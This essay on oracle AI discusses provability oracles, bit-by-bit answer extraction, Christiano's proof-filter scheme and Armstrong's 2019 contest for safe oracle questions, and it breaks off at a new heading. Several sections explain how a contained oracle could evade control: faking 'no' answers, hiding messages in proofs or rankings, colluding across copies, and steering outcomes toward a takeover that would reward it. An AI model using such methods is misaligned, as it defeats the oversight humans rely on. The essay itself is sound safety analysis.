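The verdict gave very little information about the hypothesis. Mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that it was true, and Williams reports that the conclusion did not surprise them. For someone already 99% sure, the verdict carries 0.08 bits on average. That figure assumes the oracle is certain to find a proof if the hypothesis is true. If its chance of finding one is only 50%, the figure drops to about 0.01 bits, because a 0 would then almost always mean that the oracle had failed to prove a true hypothesis.

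This count misses a use of the verdict. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a trustworthy 1 means that those consequences hold. A provability oracle would have provided that benefit in full.

Mathematicians mostly wanted the ideas in a proof rather than the verdict. In March 2026 Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof, ten days after they had learned the verdict.

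It is too early to say how much the proof will teach mathematicians. Williams considers it too long and too rough to judge. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms and proves none of them outright. The draft appeared only two days after the release, so its gaps are no surprise, but they show that a checked proof is a long way from an explanation. At first, having all 17 million lines added little to people's understanding beyond what the bit alone gave them.

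A failed attempt better illustrates why it is useful to see the oracle's work. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude could not, but its attempt produced a new result that Anthropic describes as an "unintended byproduct" of the request. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, it raised the best lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alice's box would have output a 0 and destroyed all the work, including the new bound.

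Even for this problem, stating the question took some care. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis in the shared library Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Alpöge's release also covers a generalised hypothesis about related functions, for which it uses its own statements. No machine can check that such statements mean what mathematicians intend. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros that lie off the critical line, so writing "at least 0" instead of "more than 0" would have made the statement false.

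If people could see the full proof, somebody would soon notice such a slip. A provability oracle would only return a 0, as it would if the hypothesis were false, if it were true but had no proof from the axioms, or if the oracle had given up. People could not tell whether they had mistyped the statement or whether the hypothesis was false, a result that would undermine a large part of number theory.

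### A question with a less certain answer

The Riemann hypothesis is an easy target for Bob because nearly everyone expected the answer. The invariant subspace problem is a fairer test. It concerns Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions but in which lengths and angles behave as they do in ordinary geometry. A bounded linear operator is a rule that moves the points of such a space without stretching any of them by more than a fixed factor. The problem is whether every such operator maps some smaller part of the space (a closed subspace other than the zero point alone) into itself. In finite dimensions of two or more, the answer is yes. Anthropic released a counterexample for infinite dimensions on 2 December 2026, so the answer there is no.

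For a mathematician who thought yes and no equally likely, the answer gives one bit of information, about twelve times as much as the verdict on the Riemann hypothesis gave someone who was 99% sure. But a provability oracle might not deliver that bit, because people have to choose which theorem to submit. If they submit "every such operator has an invariant subspace", they get a 0, which may only mean that the oracle couldn't find a proof. To learn that the answer is no, they also have to submit the opposite statement.

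Suppose the oracle finds a proof of a true statement half the time. Submitting one of the two statements then yields 0.31 bits on average about who is right, and submitting both yields 0.5. Submitting both takes little extra effort and anybody could think of it, but people have to remember that the answer they hoped for may be wrong.

The Lean statement also had to be specifically about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class in which lengths make sense but angles need not. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) therefore unfolded every definition in the statement to confirm that it was. Three independent checkers accepted the proof. If the statement had allowed any Banach space, they could have accepted a valid proof of a known result, and a user of Alice's box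 would have mistaken it for a new one.

### Who thought up the theorems

People guided the AI to different extents in these two cases. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes choosing the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, which was to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy setting", and guiding the work to the right analogous situation. Alpöge then writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For instance, Claude suggested how long a chain of certain constructions the argument should use, a choice that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The letter covers about six weeks. For the invariant subspace problem, Anthropic credits the paper and the Lean proof to an internal Claude model, and says its own researchers read and confirmed the work and improved its presentation.

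The users of a provability oracle supply only the theorem, so guidance about the approach is irrelevant to the bottleneck argument. In both cases, people posed the problem. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians had spent decades on invariant subspaces. People also posed the other famous problems that AI helped to settle in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow and Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart.

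This is partly a selection effect. A problem becomes famous when people fail to solve it for a long time, so no question that an AI posed last year could be on the list.

It does explain why the bottleneck has hardly slowed mathematics. By the time provers became good enough, mathematicians had built up a stock of precise questions over more than a century, and they agreed fairly well on which ones mattered. According to Williams, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, so Bob's guess that a good prover would put some fields decades ahead looks about right. His other guess, that the mathematics of alignment would gain only a month, is also plausible, since it had no comparable stock of questions.

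If the stock of existing conjectures runs out, or just the good ones do, progress depends on new conjectures, and it matters whether AI systems can supply them. Programs have produced conjectures worth a mathematician's time since the 1980s, when Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated inequalities about networks of points and links. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of them, which says that the average distance between points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. In 2021 a neural network at Google DeepMind revealed an unexpected pattern connecting two kinds of measurement on knots. Mathematicians turned the pattern into a conjecture, found that their first version was false, and proved a corrected one. Both cases relied heavily on human taste, because somebody had to decide which of the machine's findings deserved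 attention.

The new bound from Claude's failed attempt goes a little further. Anthropic had asked for one theorem, and Claude returned a different one, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. But the bound was a new answer to an existing question, and mathematicians already knew why a higher percentage would be better.

Proving a hard theorem also involves thinking up many smaller ones. In Rubinstein's check, the five main theorems of Alpöge's release depended on 1,484,729 declarations, which include definitions and intermediate results, some of them from Mathlib. The statements that people had to read and agree on took up about twenty lines. Thinking up theorems and proving them are therefore less separate than Bob makes them sound, and AI systems now think up many of the theorems needed inside a proof. Those intermediate theorems can be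 judged by whether they help to reach the target. Bob's colleagues had no such test, because they were still looking for definitions and theorems that would give them a target.

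## Recovering long answers one yes or no at a time

A provability oracle may generate a million intermediate theorems on the way to a proof, but its users receive only the checker's verdict. Perhaps they could also recover the proof by asking yes-or-no questions about one symbol at a time. This would be the strongest objection to the second premise of the bottleneck argument, that the content of a useful answer must already be in the question, because people would receive long answers that none of them had thought of.

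Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended throttling an oracle's output in 2012, and held that this does not reduce the questions people can ask. A comment on Arbital's page about the provability oracle shows how this could work. If the AI always tries its best to answer, people don't need to see its solution. They can ask whether there is a solution that starts with 1, or one that starts with 0, then ask about the next digit in the same way. The commenter admits that this is less efficient, but the condition that the AI always tries its best matters much more than the efficiency.

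### Spelling out a solution

Computer scientists call the method a search-to-decision reduction because it replaces searching for a solution with a series of decisions about whether one exists. Suppose a solution is a string of n zeros and ones, and people have a test for whether a given string is a solution.

1. Ask whether any string passes. If the answer is no, stop.
2. Ask whether any passing string begins with 0. Write down 0 for a yes and 1 for a no.
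3. Ask whether any passing string begins with the digits written so far, followed by 0. Again write 0 for a yes and 1 for a no.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are n digits.

The usual example is satisfiability, the problem SAT solvers handle. Malik and Zhang (2009) point out that even if a solver returns only yes or no, you can easily use it to construct a solution one answer at a time.

Suppose a club is choosing a committee from Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann or Ben must join. If Ben joins, Cal must join too. Ann and Cal refuse to serve together. As a formula, with a for "Ann joins" and so on, the rules are

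(a or b) and (not b or c) and (not a or not c).

The club asks an honest oracle four questions.

| Question | Answer | What the club does |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any committee that obeys the rules? | Yes | Carries on |
| Is there one without Ann? | Yes | Leaves Ann out (0) |
| Is there one without Ann and without Ben? | No | Puts Ben in (1) |
| Is there one without Ann, with Ben and without Cal? | No | Puts Cal in (1) |

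The committee is Ben and Cal, or 011, and nobody had to propose it. Asking four questions is hardly better than checking all eight possible committees by hand. But with 100 people, the club would need only 101 questions to find the right committee among about 10^30.

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2010) applied this method to an oracle that wants to destroy human civilisation but cares even more about its own survival. Each question goes to a fresh copy of the oracle, which has ten minutes to give a proof to a filter. The filter reports only whether the proof is valid. People release each copy that succeeds into a world from which it can't reach ours, and destroy each copy that fails. They ask for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until a copy finds one, then recover the proof's digits from left to right.

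Recovering a proof one yes or no at a time takes about two questions per bit. A proof of ten million bits would need twenty million questions, which would take 380 years at ten minutes each. Christiano also sketched a much faster version, which needs about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion bits, or a little over thirteen hours. Some of the questions find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. The rest add random constraints, each satisfied by half of all possible proofs, such as requiring an even number of ones among some randomly chosen digits. If a million valid proofs exist, twenty constraints leave about one. The filter then lets that whole proof through.

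Although a low-bandwidth oracle is meant to output only a few bits, the length of a trillion-bit message arguably does no harm if only one message can pass the filter, because the oracle then cannot choose what the message contains. The commenter jimrandomh wrote that the procedure works by "taking away all degrees of freedom besides correctness".

### A "no" that nobody can check

Christiano later added a note to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Its weakness is that an oracle can fake a no by withholding a proof, although it cannot fake a yes, because the filter requires a proof.

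In the committee example, the oracle can choose the solution with a single lie. Suppose it wants Ann in charge. When the club asks whether there is a valid committee without Ann, the oracle falsely answers no, so the club includes her. The club then asks whether there is one with Ann but not Ben, and whether there is one with Ann but neither Ben nor Cal. The oracle truthfully answers yes to both. The club ends up with a committee of Ann alone, which obeys every rule.

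Here the oracle could choose between only two solutions, which gave it one bit of influence. A long proof gives it far more choices, because the oracle can reorder steps and rename variables without making the proof invalid. If it can set a thousandth of the bits in a million-bit proof this way, it has 1,000 bits to work with, enough to hide a message of about 125 characters. Christiano had worried that a valid proof could also contain a threat.

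The threat of destruction was supposed to keep each copy honest. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the copies could cooperate without contact, because each could work out that the others were in the same position and would reason the same way. A few copies would then sacrifice themselves by answering no, so that the digits spelled the message they all wanted. Christiano answered that a copy that cares only about its own release gains nothing from such a sacrifice. That is true if people can build an oracle with precisely that preference, but jimrandomh, who had defended the logic of the scheme, doubted that they could. An oracle might, for example, expect a later takeover to undo its punishment in a way people had not foreseen.

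### Making the oracle prove that there is no solution

The 2022 post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes a repair to the method that does not rely on the oracle's motives. A checker would accept a "no" only if the oracle proved it.

The oracle can easily prove a yes by giving a solution, but proving a no means showing that every possible solution fails. Sometimes a short proof can show this. One of Malik and Zhang's examples is a formula with two variables and four conditions, each of which excludes a different one of the four possible combinations of values, so none is left. But nobody knows how to give a short proof of this ordinary kind for every formula that has no solution, and most complexity theorists doubt that it is possible.

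The post turns to interactive proofs instead. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrustworthy prover exchanges messages with a simple checker, and the checker uses random numbers that the prover cannot foresee. The oracle's false claim that there is no committee without Ann can illustrate one standard method. Let b be 1 if Ben joins and 0 if he doesn't, and let c do the same for Cal. With Ann out, the expression

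b(1 − b + bc)

equals 1 for a committee that obeys the rules and 0 for any other. So the claim that there is no such committee amounts to the claim that this expression adds up to 0 over the four combinations of b and c. The true total is 1.

A checker could add up four cases itself but not 10^30, so it handles one variable at a time. It asks the oracle to add the two cases for Cal and report the sum as a formula in b. The correct formula is 2b − b², which is 0 when b = 0 and 1 when b = 1. An oracle that claims the total is 0 must report a different formula, such as 0 for every b. The checker then picks a random value for b, such as 5, even though that value doesn't describe any committee. At b = 5, the correct formula gives −15 and the false one gives 0. Two different quadratic formulas can agree at no more than two values, so if the checker chooses from a large enough range, a false formula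 has almost no chance of matching the correct one at the chosen value.

The oracle now has to defend a new false claim, that the two cases for Cal add up to 0 when b = 5. The checker asks for a formula in c. The correct one is 25c − 20, but the oracle must again report a different one. The checker picks another random value, such as c = 7. No variables remain, so it can put 5 and 7 into the original expression itself. It gets 155. The oracle's formula almost certainly gives a different value, so the checker rejects the claim. With 100 variables, this takes 100 similar rounds.

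In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved a theorem, IP = PSPACE, that shows how far such methods reach. IP is the class of yes/no questions that a fast checker can settle through a conversation of this kind. PSPACE is the class that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Because the two classes are the same, a powerful enough prover can convince a fast checker of the answer to any PSPACE question, and a prover who lies will almost certainly fail. This covers some extremely hard questions, such as who wins under perfect play in large versions of many board games.

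The 2022 post uses this to leave the oracle nothing to choose. People ask for the shortest solution or, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in dictionary order. Only one string fits that description. A computer could find it by trying every string in order, which takes an enormous amount of time but little memory, so the task falls within PSPACE. In the club example, the string is 011, which stands for Ben and Cal. The oracle can no longer get Ann appointed, because it cannot prove that there is no committee without her. It can now influence the result only by withholding an answer, which is described in the post as a potentially fatal problem.

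The repair is sound in principle but may require too much computation. In the committee protocol, even an honest oracle has to report exact totals over every remaining combination. With 100 variables, that means sums of around 10^30 terms unless the oracle finds a shortcut. The oracle may have excellent reasons to believe that no solution exists but still be unable to carry out the proof. The post leaves open how much extra work the prover would have to do.

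Asking for the shortest solution makes this worse. Christiano thought that a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but very much doubted that they could prove they had found the shortest proof. That would require ruling out every shorter string of symbols. People could settle for the shortest proof the oracle can find, as Christiano's scheme did, but then they are trusting its "no" answers again. So the full guarantee is more realistic for modest puzzles than for the long answers that made the method attractive.

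### Two five-bit answers

If people can't demand proofs, recovering an answer bit by bit largely undoes the limit on output. An n-bit answer takes n bits to send, whether the oracle sends them all at once or one at a time.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the danger with designers who trust no message longer than five bits but whose question has 1,024 possible answers. The designers could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can verify the first half by itself, they can safely reward the first oracle, shut it down, and do the same with the second. But if they can't verify anything until they have both halves, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, expecting the whole to get them both released. Even if the designers have inspected all 32 five-bit messages, they haven't inspected the 1,024 possible pairs.

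Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore favour questions that people can break into parts, verifying each part before asking for the next. A formal puzzle with interactive proofs meets this condition because the checker confirms every yes and every no as it arrives. Picking the best of 1,024 research projects does not meet it, because the first five bits would narrow the list to 32, and people could hardly tell whether the best project was among them without carrying out many of the projects.

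### Somebody still has to write the test

Every step so far has assumed a test that distinguishes solutions from failures. The club's three rules were such a test, and a checker such as Lean can test a proof. People no longer have to write the candidate answers, but they have to write a specification precise enough for a machine to apply.

This is much more useful for some problems than for others. Suppose an engineer wants a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers using at most 5,000 gates. The engineer can count the gates and require the right product for every pair of inputs without knowing how to design the circuit. (Interactive proofs can establish a "no" answer to the question of whether any pair gives a wrong product.) The method is even more useful to mathematicians, because one checker works for every theorem they can state.

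Suppose people ask for a good plan for AI safety. The oracle can easily spell out a document letter by letter, but the test would have to accept plans that work and reject all the ones that only look as if they would. Such a test is as hard to write as the formal definition of "safe" that a provability oracle would need. A list of candidate plans may well be easier to write than a specification. Eight people can each propose a plan without agreeing on a formal definition of a good one, although they would still need some way to reward the oracle for its choice.

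*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* accepts that the main obstacle is the lack of a mathematical definition of the questions people want to solve. It assesses whether several possible uses would work and whether they would be pivotal, meaning they would prevent a catastrophe.

| Use | What people must specify | Would it work? | Would it be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, software, hardware and code-breaking | The theorem, or what the product must do | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
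| More capable AI components | A measure of performance | Probably | No |
| AI systems that people can interpret | Which programs count as interpretable | Unclear | Maybe |
| Molecular machines | The devices and how to make them, in mathematical terms | Unclear | Clearly |

Nobody is sure how to write the specification for the uses that might save the world. For molecular machines, the post leaves open how hard the specification would be to write and how much of the design work it would leave to the AI. A reader had the same difficulty in the discussion *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, which asked how to use a fast solver for a standard form of satisfiability. The reader replied that, without specific knowledge of how to create a friendly AI, the best use would be to make huge amounts of money and spend it on that goal.

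People could try to avoid the specification by judging the answers themselves. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2018) explores a version of this idea by imagining a genie that can answer only by pointing to evidence that any competent person can check without trusting the genie. One of his examples is the location of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. Yes/no questions work well here. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres, so 29 halvings are enough to pick out a single square kilometre. A ship can then search it, and the crew don't need a formal definition of a wreck to recognise one. A dishonest oracle could send the ship to the wrong place, but the crew would find out when they arrived.

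Plans are harder to check than wrecks. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected that the plans that would solve climate change are not the same as the plans that sound good to people. Asking for the first of the shortest solutions doesn't help. If the test is whether a panel of experts approves, the method returns the shortest document that wins their approval, which may have little to do with a good plan. This could happen even if the oracle had no bad intentions. Stephens-Davidowitz suggested also asking whether any argument would convince people that the plan is a really bad idea. This would catch some bad plans, but it depends on the same fallible judges, and Stephens-Davidowitz still suspected that an adversarial oracle was far more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia.

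The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proved a more general result, the yes-no theorem, in his logic of inquiry. There, an inquirer reaches conclusions by combining deduction with answers from some source, such as a witness or an experiment. Hintikka proved that whatever the inquirer can conclude by asking questions of any kind, they can also conclude by asking only yes/no questions. If the answer to "who did it?" would have been "Ben", the inquirer could have asked "did Ben do it?", provided they thought of asking about Ben. The theorem guarantees that suitable yes/no questions exist but doesn't provide a way to find them.

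Bit-by-bit extraction can recover a long answer because each question follows mechanically from the answers before it. People could use it to get a plan for AI safety, starting by asking whether the best plan begins with a letter from A to M. They would eventually have a complete document, but they would not know what the oracle had taken "best" to mean and would have no way to check.

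## A public contest to find good questions

Anyone who had an oracle would probably ask other people what to ask it, and might offer money for the best suggestion. In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions, although nobody had such an oracle. The entries are a useful record of what interested people write when asked for such questions.

### Two calls for questions

Armstrong had already asked for questions without offering a prize. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* (2012), he invited LessWrong readers to send suggestions to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. The post drew 41 comments, but most argued about whether an oracle could be safe at all, and one reader complained that the others were avoiding the question.

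Only a handful of the comments suggest questions for the oracle. One reader wanted to ask how to write a friendly AI, and how to start a business that makes a lot of money quickly without revealing that its owners have an oracle. Another wanted to ask the oracle what questions to ask it. Nobody supplied a list of answers or a reward, which is unsurprising because the low-bandwidth design came five years later. Wei Dai, a regular on the forum, called the request "a really bad question", because whether a question is safe also depends on how people build and contain the oracle, what it knows, and what they do with the answer.

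The 2019 post, *Contest*, was much more specific. It asked for questions that would get information out of an oracle without increasing risk, and entrants could write for two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle and the counterfactual oracle. The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on rare, random occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system scores the answer against what happens. Because it earns nothing when people read the answer, it has no incentive to manipulate them, even if the answer is long.

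Armstrong offered $350 for the best question for each design and set aside $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. People could enter as often as they liked through 31 August 2019, and Armstrong announced the winners on 17 June 2020.

### What people sent in

The thread contains about 47 entries for the low-bandwidth oracle, counting each question separately. Some are borderline, so another reader's count might differ by a few.

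| What the entry supplies | Entries |
|---|---|
| A list of answers, an episode and a reward | 7 |
| A list and a reward, with the end of the episode only implied | 7 |
| No list, or no reward | 30 |
| A way to build or test oracles, not a question | 3 |

One of the seven complete entries asks whether an earthquake of a certain size will strike a certain area within a certain time. The oracle may answer yes or no. A no earns nothing, a false alarm costs 1 point, and a correct yes earns 1/p − 1 points, where people choose p. If the oracle thinks the chance of an earthquake is q, it expects a yes to earn

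q(1/p − 1) − (1 − q) = q/p − 1

points, which is positive only if q is greater than p. So people who would evacuate a town at a 20% risk can set p at 0.2, and a yes will mean that the oracle puts the risk above 20%. The answer can't cause an earthquake, so it can't be self-fulfilling either, and Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions of this kind.

Most entries were much less careful. One comment contained twelve of the thirty incomplete entries, including "Which global risk is neglected?" and a request for the most important question to ask, in less than 100 words. Armstrong replied that none of the twelve could go to the low-bandwidth oracle because "you need a list of answers". After seeing some early entries, he had also added a rule to *Contest* that entrants must "decide on the length of each episode, and how the outcome is calculated".

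The rule addresses the omission that is often harder to fix, the lack of a way to score the answer. Anyone could turn "Which global risk is neglected?" into a list of ten risks in a minute, and an entrant who asked for the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox (why we see no sign of aliens) suggested several candidates. But nobody would know by the end of an episode whether the oracle had picked the right one. The first of the twelve questions, which asked whether it is theoretically possible to create a safe superintelligent AI, has the same problem. Its possible answers were yes and no, but no rewording would give people a way to score the oracle's choice.

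With a week to go, Armstrong (2019) complained in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* that some entrants "clearly didn't understand how these types of Oracles worked". He told people to include an automated way of checking the answer. That requirement was stricter than the eventual judging, since both winning questions for the low-bandwidth oracle rely on people to assess the result.

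The thirty incomplete entries don't show that most people can't write a usable question. Bad entries carried no penalty, the prizes were small, and the oracle was imaginary. The person who sent twelve explained that the title had immediately brought them to mind. Entrants also didn't know how capable the oracle was supposed to be. When Wei Dai asked what to assume, Armstrong declined to choose, because the prize might go to a very effective idea that assumed very little, or to a fantastically effective one that assumed more. Doctors using a real oracle to help a dying patient would presumably write the list more carefully.

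Nobody could test the entries by running them, so a prize means only that Armstrong liked the idea. A bigger contest might not have produced many more ideas. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest for ways to get an AI to report what it knows. Several entries contained something new to the organisers, but most explored approaches they had already considered.

Skill seems to have mattered a good deal, though. Wei Dai wrote five of the fourteen entries that had both a list and a reward. People who need one good question can ignore the bad ones, so the best entries are better evidence of how much question writing limits the oracle than the average entry is.

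### The two winners

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Wei Dai and a user called William_S shared the low-bandwidth prize. (Wei Dai also won the counterfactual prize, for ideas such as having the oracle predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum. The best entries for that design generally used the oracle to find out what people would have achieved by doing the work themselves.)

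Wei Dai's winning question, "Pre-Crime 2", asks where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. Each candidate answer is a pair of map coordinates plus a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. The police search there, and if they find enough evidence, they do a more thorough search of whoever it implicates. The oracle's reward depends on how serious a crime they uncover. Wei Dai suggests in the *Contest* entry that this could support a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to prevent threats to human survival.

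This is a clever question because the police don't have to name a suspect or even think of the kind of crime. If somebody is making a weapon that no detective has heard of, its location is still on the list. But the police do need to recognise the evidence when they see it, which may be hard if the weapon is strange enough.

William_S's question, "Plan Criticism", is about a plan for building an AI that shares human goals. People list lines of thought that might reveal problems with the plan, such as open questions or ways it could fail. The oracle picks one, and people pick another at random. They spend a fixed time thinking about both, and the oracle gets its reward if they judge its choice more useful.

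The oracle outputs four bits to pick one of sixteen lines of thought. Somebody still has to think of the sixteen, but this is easier than thinking of the flaw. "What happens if two operators give conflicting orders?" is a useful item even if its author has no idea that the answer is disastrous. People find the flaw themselves once they know where to look, so the result can contain much more than they wrote on the list. But if no item leads anywhere near the flaw, the oracle can't help them find it.

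### Candidates that nobody has to invent

The two winners get their candidates in very different ways. For one, people have to invent lines of criticism, while for the other, a program can list every location on Earth without any information about crime. Several other entries also use lists that a program can generate.

Wei Dai's "Bug Finder" uses the oracle to find the most serious bug in a piece of software. The candidate answers pair every location in the code with a type of bug, such as "buffer overflow" or "insecure cryptography". The type "other" covers bugs that fit no named type. Experts examine the chosen location, and the reward depends on how serious a bug they find.

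In "Overlooked Comment", also by Wei Dai, the oracle is asked which existing comment on a forum deserves more attention. Judges see its choice mixed with a few random comments, without knowing which is which, and say what score each should have. The reward is the judges' average score for the oracle's choice minus the score forum users gave it. A short output can therefore direct people to a long, useful text that the oracle had no chance to write. The oracle could still choose the comment that will impress the judges most, whether or not the comment is right.

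At the other extreme is Wei Dai's "Consequentialist", in which the oracle picks the best course of action from a list "generated by humans". People carry it out, and judges later assess the consequences. Wei Dai notes that this more or less includes all of his other entries for the low-bandwidth oracle. It is the most general question in the contest because it leaves all the difficult work to whoever writes the list.

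Having good options on the list isn't always enough. A user called cousin_it pointed out that if a hostile AI is about to arise and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle may recommend a different action, because the hostile AI could then take over and give the oracle the maximum reward.

The table shows how much output each list would require. The figure of a million projects comes from Armstrong's post. The other list sizes are illustrative, except for the number of squares on the Earth's surface.

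| Question | Candidates | Who must think of them | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Criticism | 16 lines of thought | People | 4 |
| Which AI safety project to fund | 1,000,000 projects | People | 20 |
| Overlooked Comment | 1,000,000 comments | Nobody | 20 |
| Bug Finder | 1,000,000 lines of code, 4 types of bug | Nobody | 22 |
| Pre-Crime 2 | 5.1 trillion ten-metre squares | Nobody | 42 |

The two twenty-bit lists are equally long, but the comments already exist, while people have to invent the projects. If each project takes one hour to think up and write down, a million of them take about 500 years of full-time work. People who have to invent the candidates will therefore usually run out of ideas long before they reach the limit on output. That limit becomes the main constraint when a program can list the candidates.

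The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so choosing one ten-metre square takes log2(5.1 × 10^12), or about 42 bits. Designers who trust only five bits could divide the Earth into 32 regions, but each would be nearly the size of Russia, too large to help a detective. Nine oracles could supply five bits each, but nobody could check the first eight answers until the ninth arrived. It is better to search a smaller area, such as a city of 1,000 square kilometres, which contains ten million squares and takes about 23 bits.

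People can also use what they already know to shorten a list. A reply to "Bug Finder" suggests running existing software that estimates where faults are likely. If people keep only the thousand most suspicious lines of code, the answer shrinks from 22 bits to 12. But then the oracle can't point to a bug anywhere else, so the list is again limited by how well people, or their tools, understand the problem.

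Another entry in *Contest* is a method for limiting the oracle's influence without shortening the list of permitted answers. The oracle has to prove that it has made no answer more than c times as likely as a random draw from the list would. A program then draws the answer. With c = 32, the oracle has only five bits of influence, even if the list contains trillions of items. But it can also give only five bits of help, which can raise the chance of drawing the right square from one in 5.1 trillion to one in 160 billion. The method is more promising when a large share of the possible answers would be good enough.

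A bit of a map reference is probably less dangerous than a bit of prose, because coordinates can't persuade anyone. People can't inspect trillions of map squares, but they can see that every item is only a place. The oracle could still do harm by choosing where the police go, for example by sending them to break up the one laboratory about to discover what the oracle was doing.

Lists become much more dangerous when the oracle may combine items. In Wei Dai's entry, "Evacuation!", the oracle predicts where natural disasters will strike, and its answer can be any set of neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood is either in the set or not, which adds one bit. A country with 10,000 neighbourhoods therefore gives the oracle 10,000 bits, enough to encode 1,250 characters of text. If the oracle could name only one neighbourhood, it would output about 13 bits.

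James_Miller suggested giving the oracle a list of all the chemical elements and many compounds. The oracle would choose up to seven, with percentages, as the recipe for a new material, and its reward would rise with the auction price of the property rights. Choosing seven substances from a list of 10,000 takes about 81 bits, before counting the percentages. Donald Hobson replied that the oracle would do best by inventing something obviously very dangerous, because governments would bid against each other to keep it out of other hands. Inspecting every substance on the list would not reveal this danger.

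One entry comes close to having a program list the ideas too. It splits existing writing about AI alignment into paragraphs and asks the oracle which one most deserves further work. Researchers study the chosen paragraph for perhaps three months, then rate their progress against a sensible baseline. This is "Plan Criticism" without having to invent the criticisms, and choosing among a million paragraphs takes only 20 bits. It should work well if the important flaw is a hidden assumption in something already written.

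After the contest closed, John Maxwell proposed letting the oracle highlight up to three paragraphs from a large body of papers and posts, plus some lines of the design it is criticising. Maxwell reasoned that an unforeseen flaw will probably resemble a problem people have seen before. That seems sensible, but even without the design lines, choosing three paragraphs from a million takes about 57 bits.

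A program could go further and list every possible string of 100 letters and spaces. The list would contain many ideas that nobody has had. But picking one string would take 475 bits, so the oracle would in effect be writing free text.

### Judging an answer when nobody knows the truth

Police can see whether they have found a crime, but people who fund a research project never find out what the other 999,999 projects would have achieved. *Contest* avoids this problem by using the comparison that Armstrong and O'Rourke used for research projects. People fund the oracle's chosen team and a randomly picked team for a year, then reward the oracle if they judge that its team did better.

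Nobody has to know which project was best for this to work. If B is a random draw, then

E[score of A − score of B] = E[score of A] − average score.

The average doesn't depend on the oracle's choice, so an oracle that maximises the difference will pick the project with the highest expected score, just as it would without B. The comparison makes the reward steadier, because anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, such as a good year for the whole field or a generous panel. But people must spend a year's funding on a project they chose by lottery.

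This argument requires a reward that depends on how much better A is, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's does. The contest post and "Plan Criticism" reward the oracle simply for winning, which can change the best choice. Suppose one line of thought always yields a small improvement worth 2 points. Another has a 10% chance of exposing a fatal flaw, worth 100 points, and otherwise yields nothing. A typical random line yields 1 point.

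| | Chance of beating the random line | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| Small improvement | 100% | +1 |
| Possible fatal flaw | 10% | +9 |

An oracle rewarded only for winning will recommend the small improvement. William_S wanted judges to treat the discovery of a fatal flaw as very useful, but this makes no difference if every win earns the same reward. Basing the reward on the margin of the win would easily fix this. Still, the problem shows that even a prize-winning question can direct the oracle to the wrong answer.

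The judges may also favour the oracle's choice because they know a superintelligence made it. "Overlooked Comment" avoids this by hiding which comment the oracle chose. Another entry hides the oracle's ranking of a million experiments. A program picks three of them at random, and people carry those out before learning anything about the ranking. Experts then rank the three by how much practical knowledge they produced, and the oracle scores only if it ranked them in the same order. Afterwards, people see the oracle's top ten.

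Unfortunately, the top ten hardly affect the score, because the chance that any of them is among the three experiments is only about one in 33,000. Yet the choice of ten experiments from a million can carry about 178 bits. An oracle with nothing else to gain will still rank the experiments honestly, but one that has a use for a 178-bit message can send it with almost no effect on its score.

Comparison with a random pick can't correct an error that favours one candidate. The entrant who proposed picking paragraphs admitted that the oracle would maximise apparent rather than actual insight. Armstrong replied that this would remain a problem until people could measure actual insight. A line of thought that leads researchers to an elegant but false conclusion will beat almost any random alternative if they don't notice the error by the end of the episode.

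## Asking about a problem one does not understand

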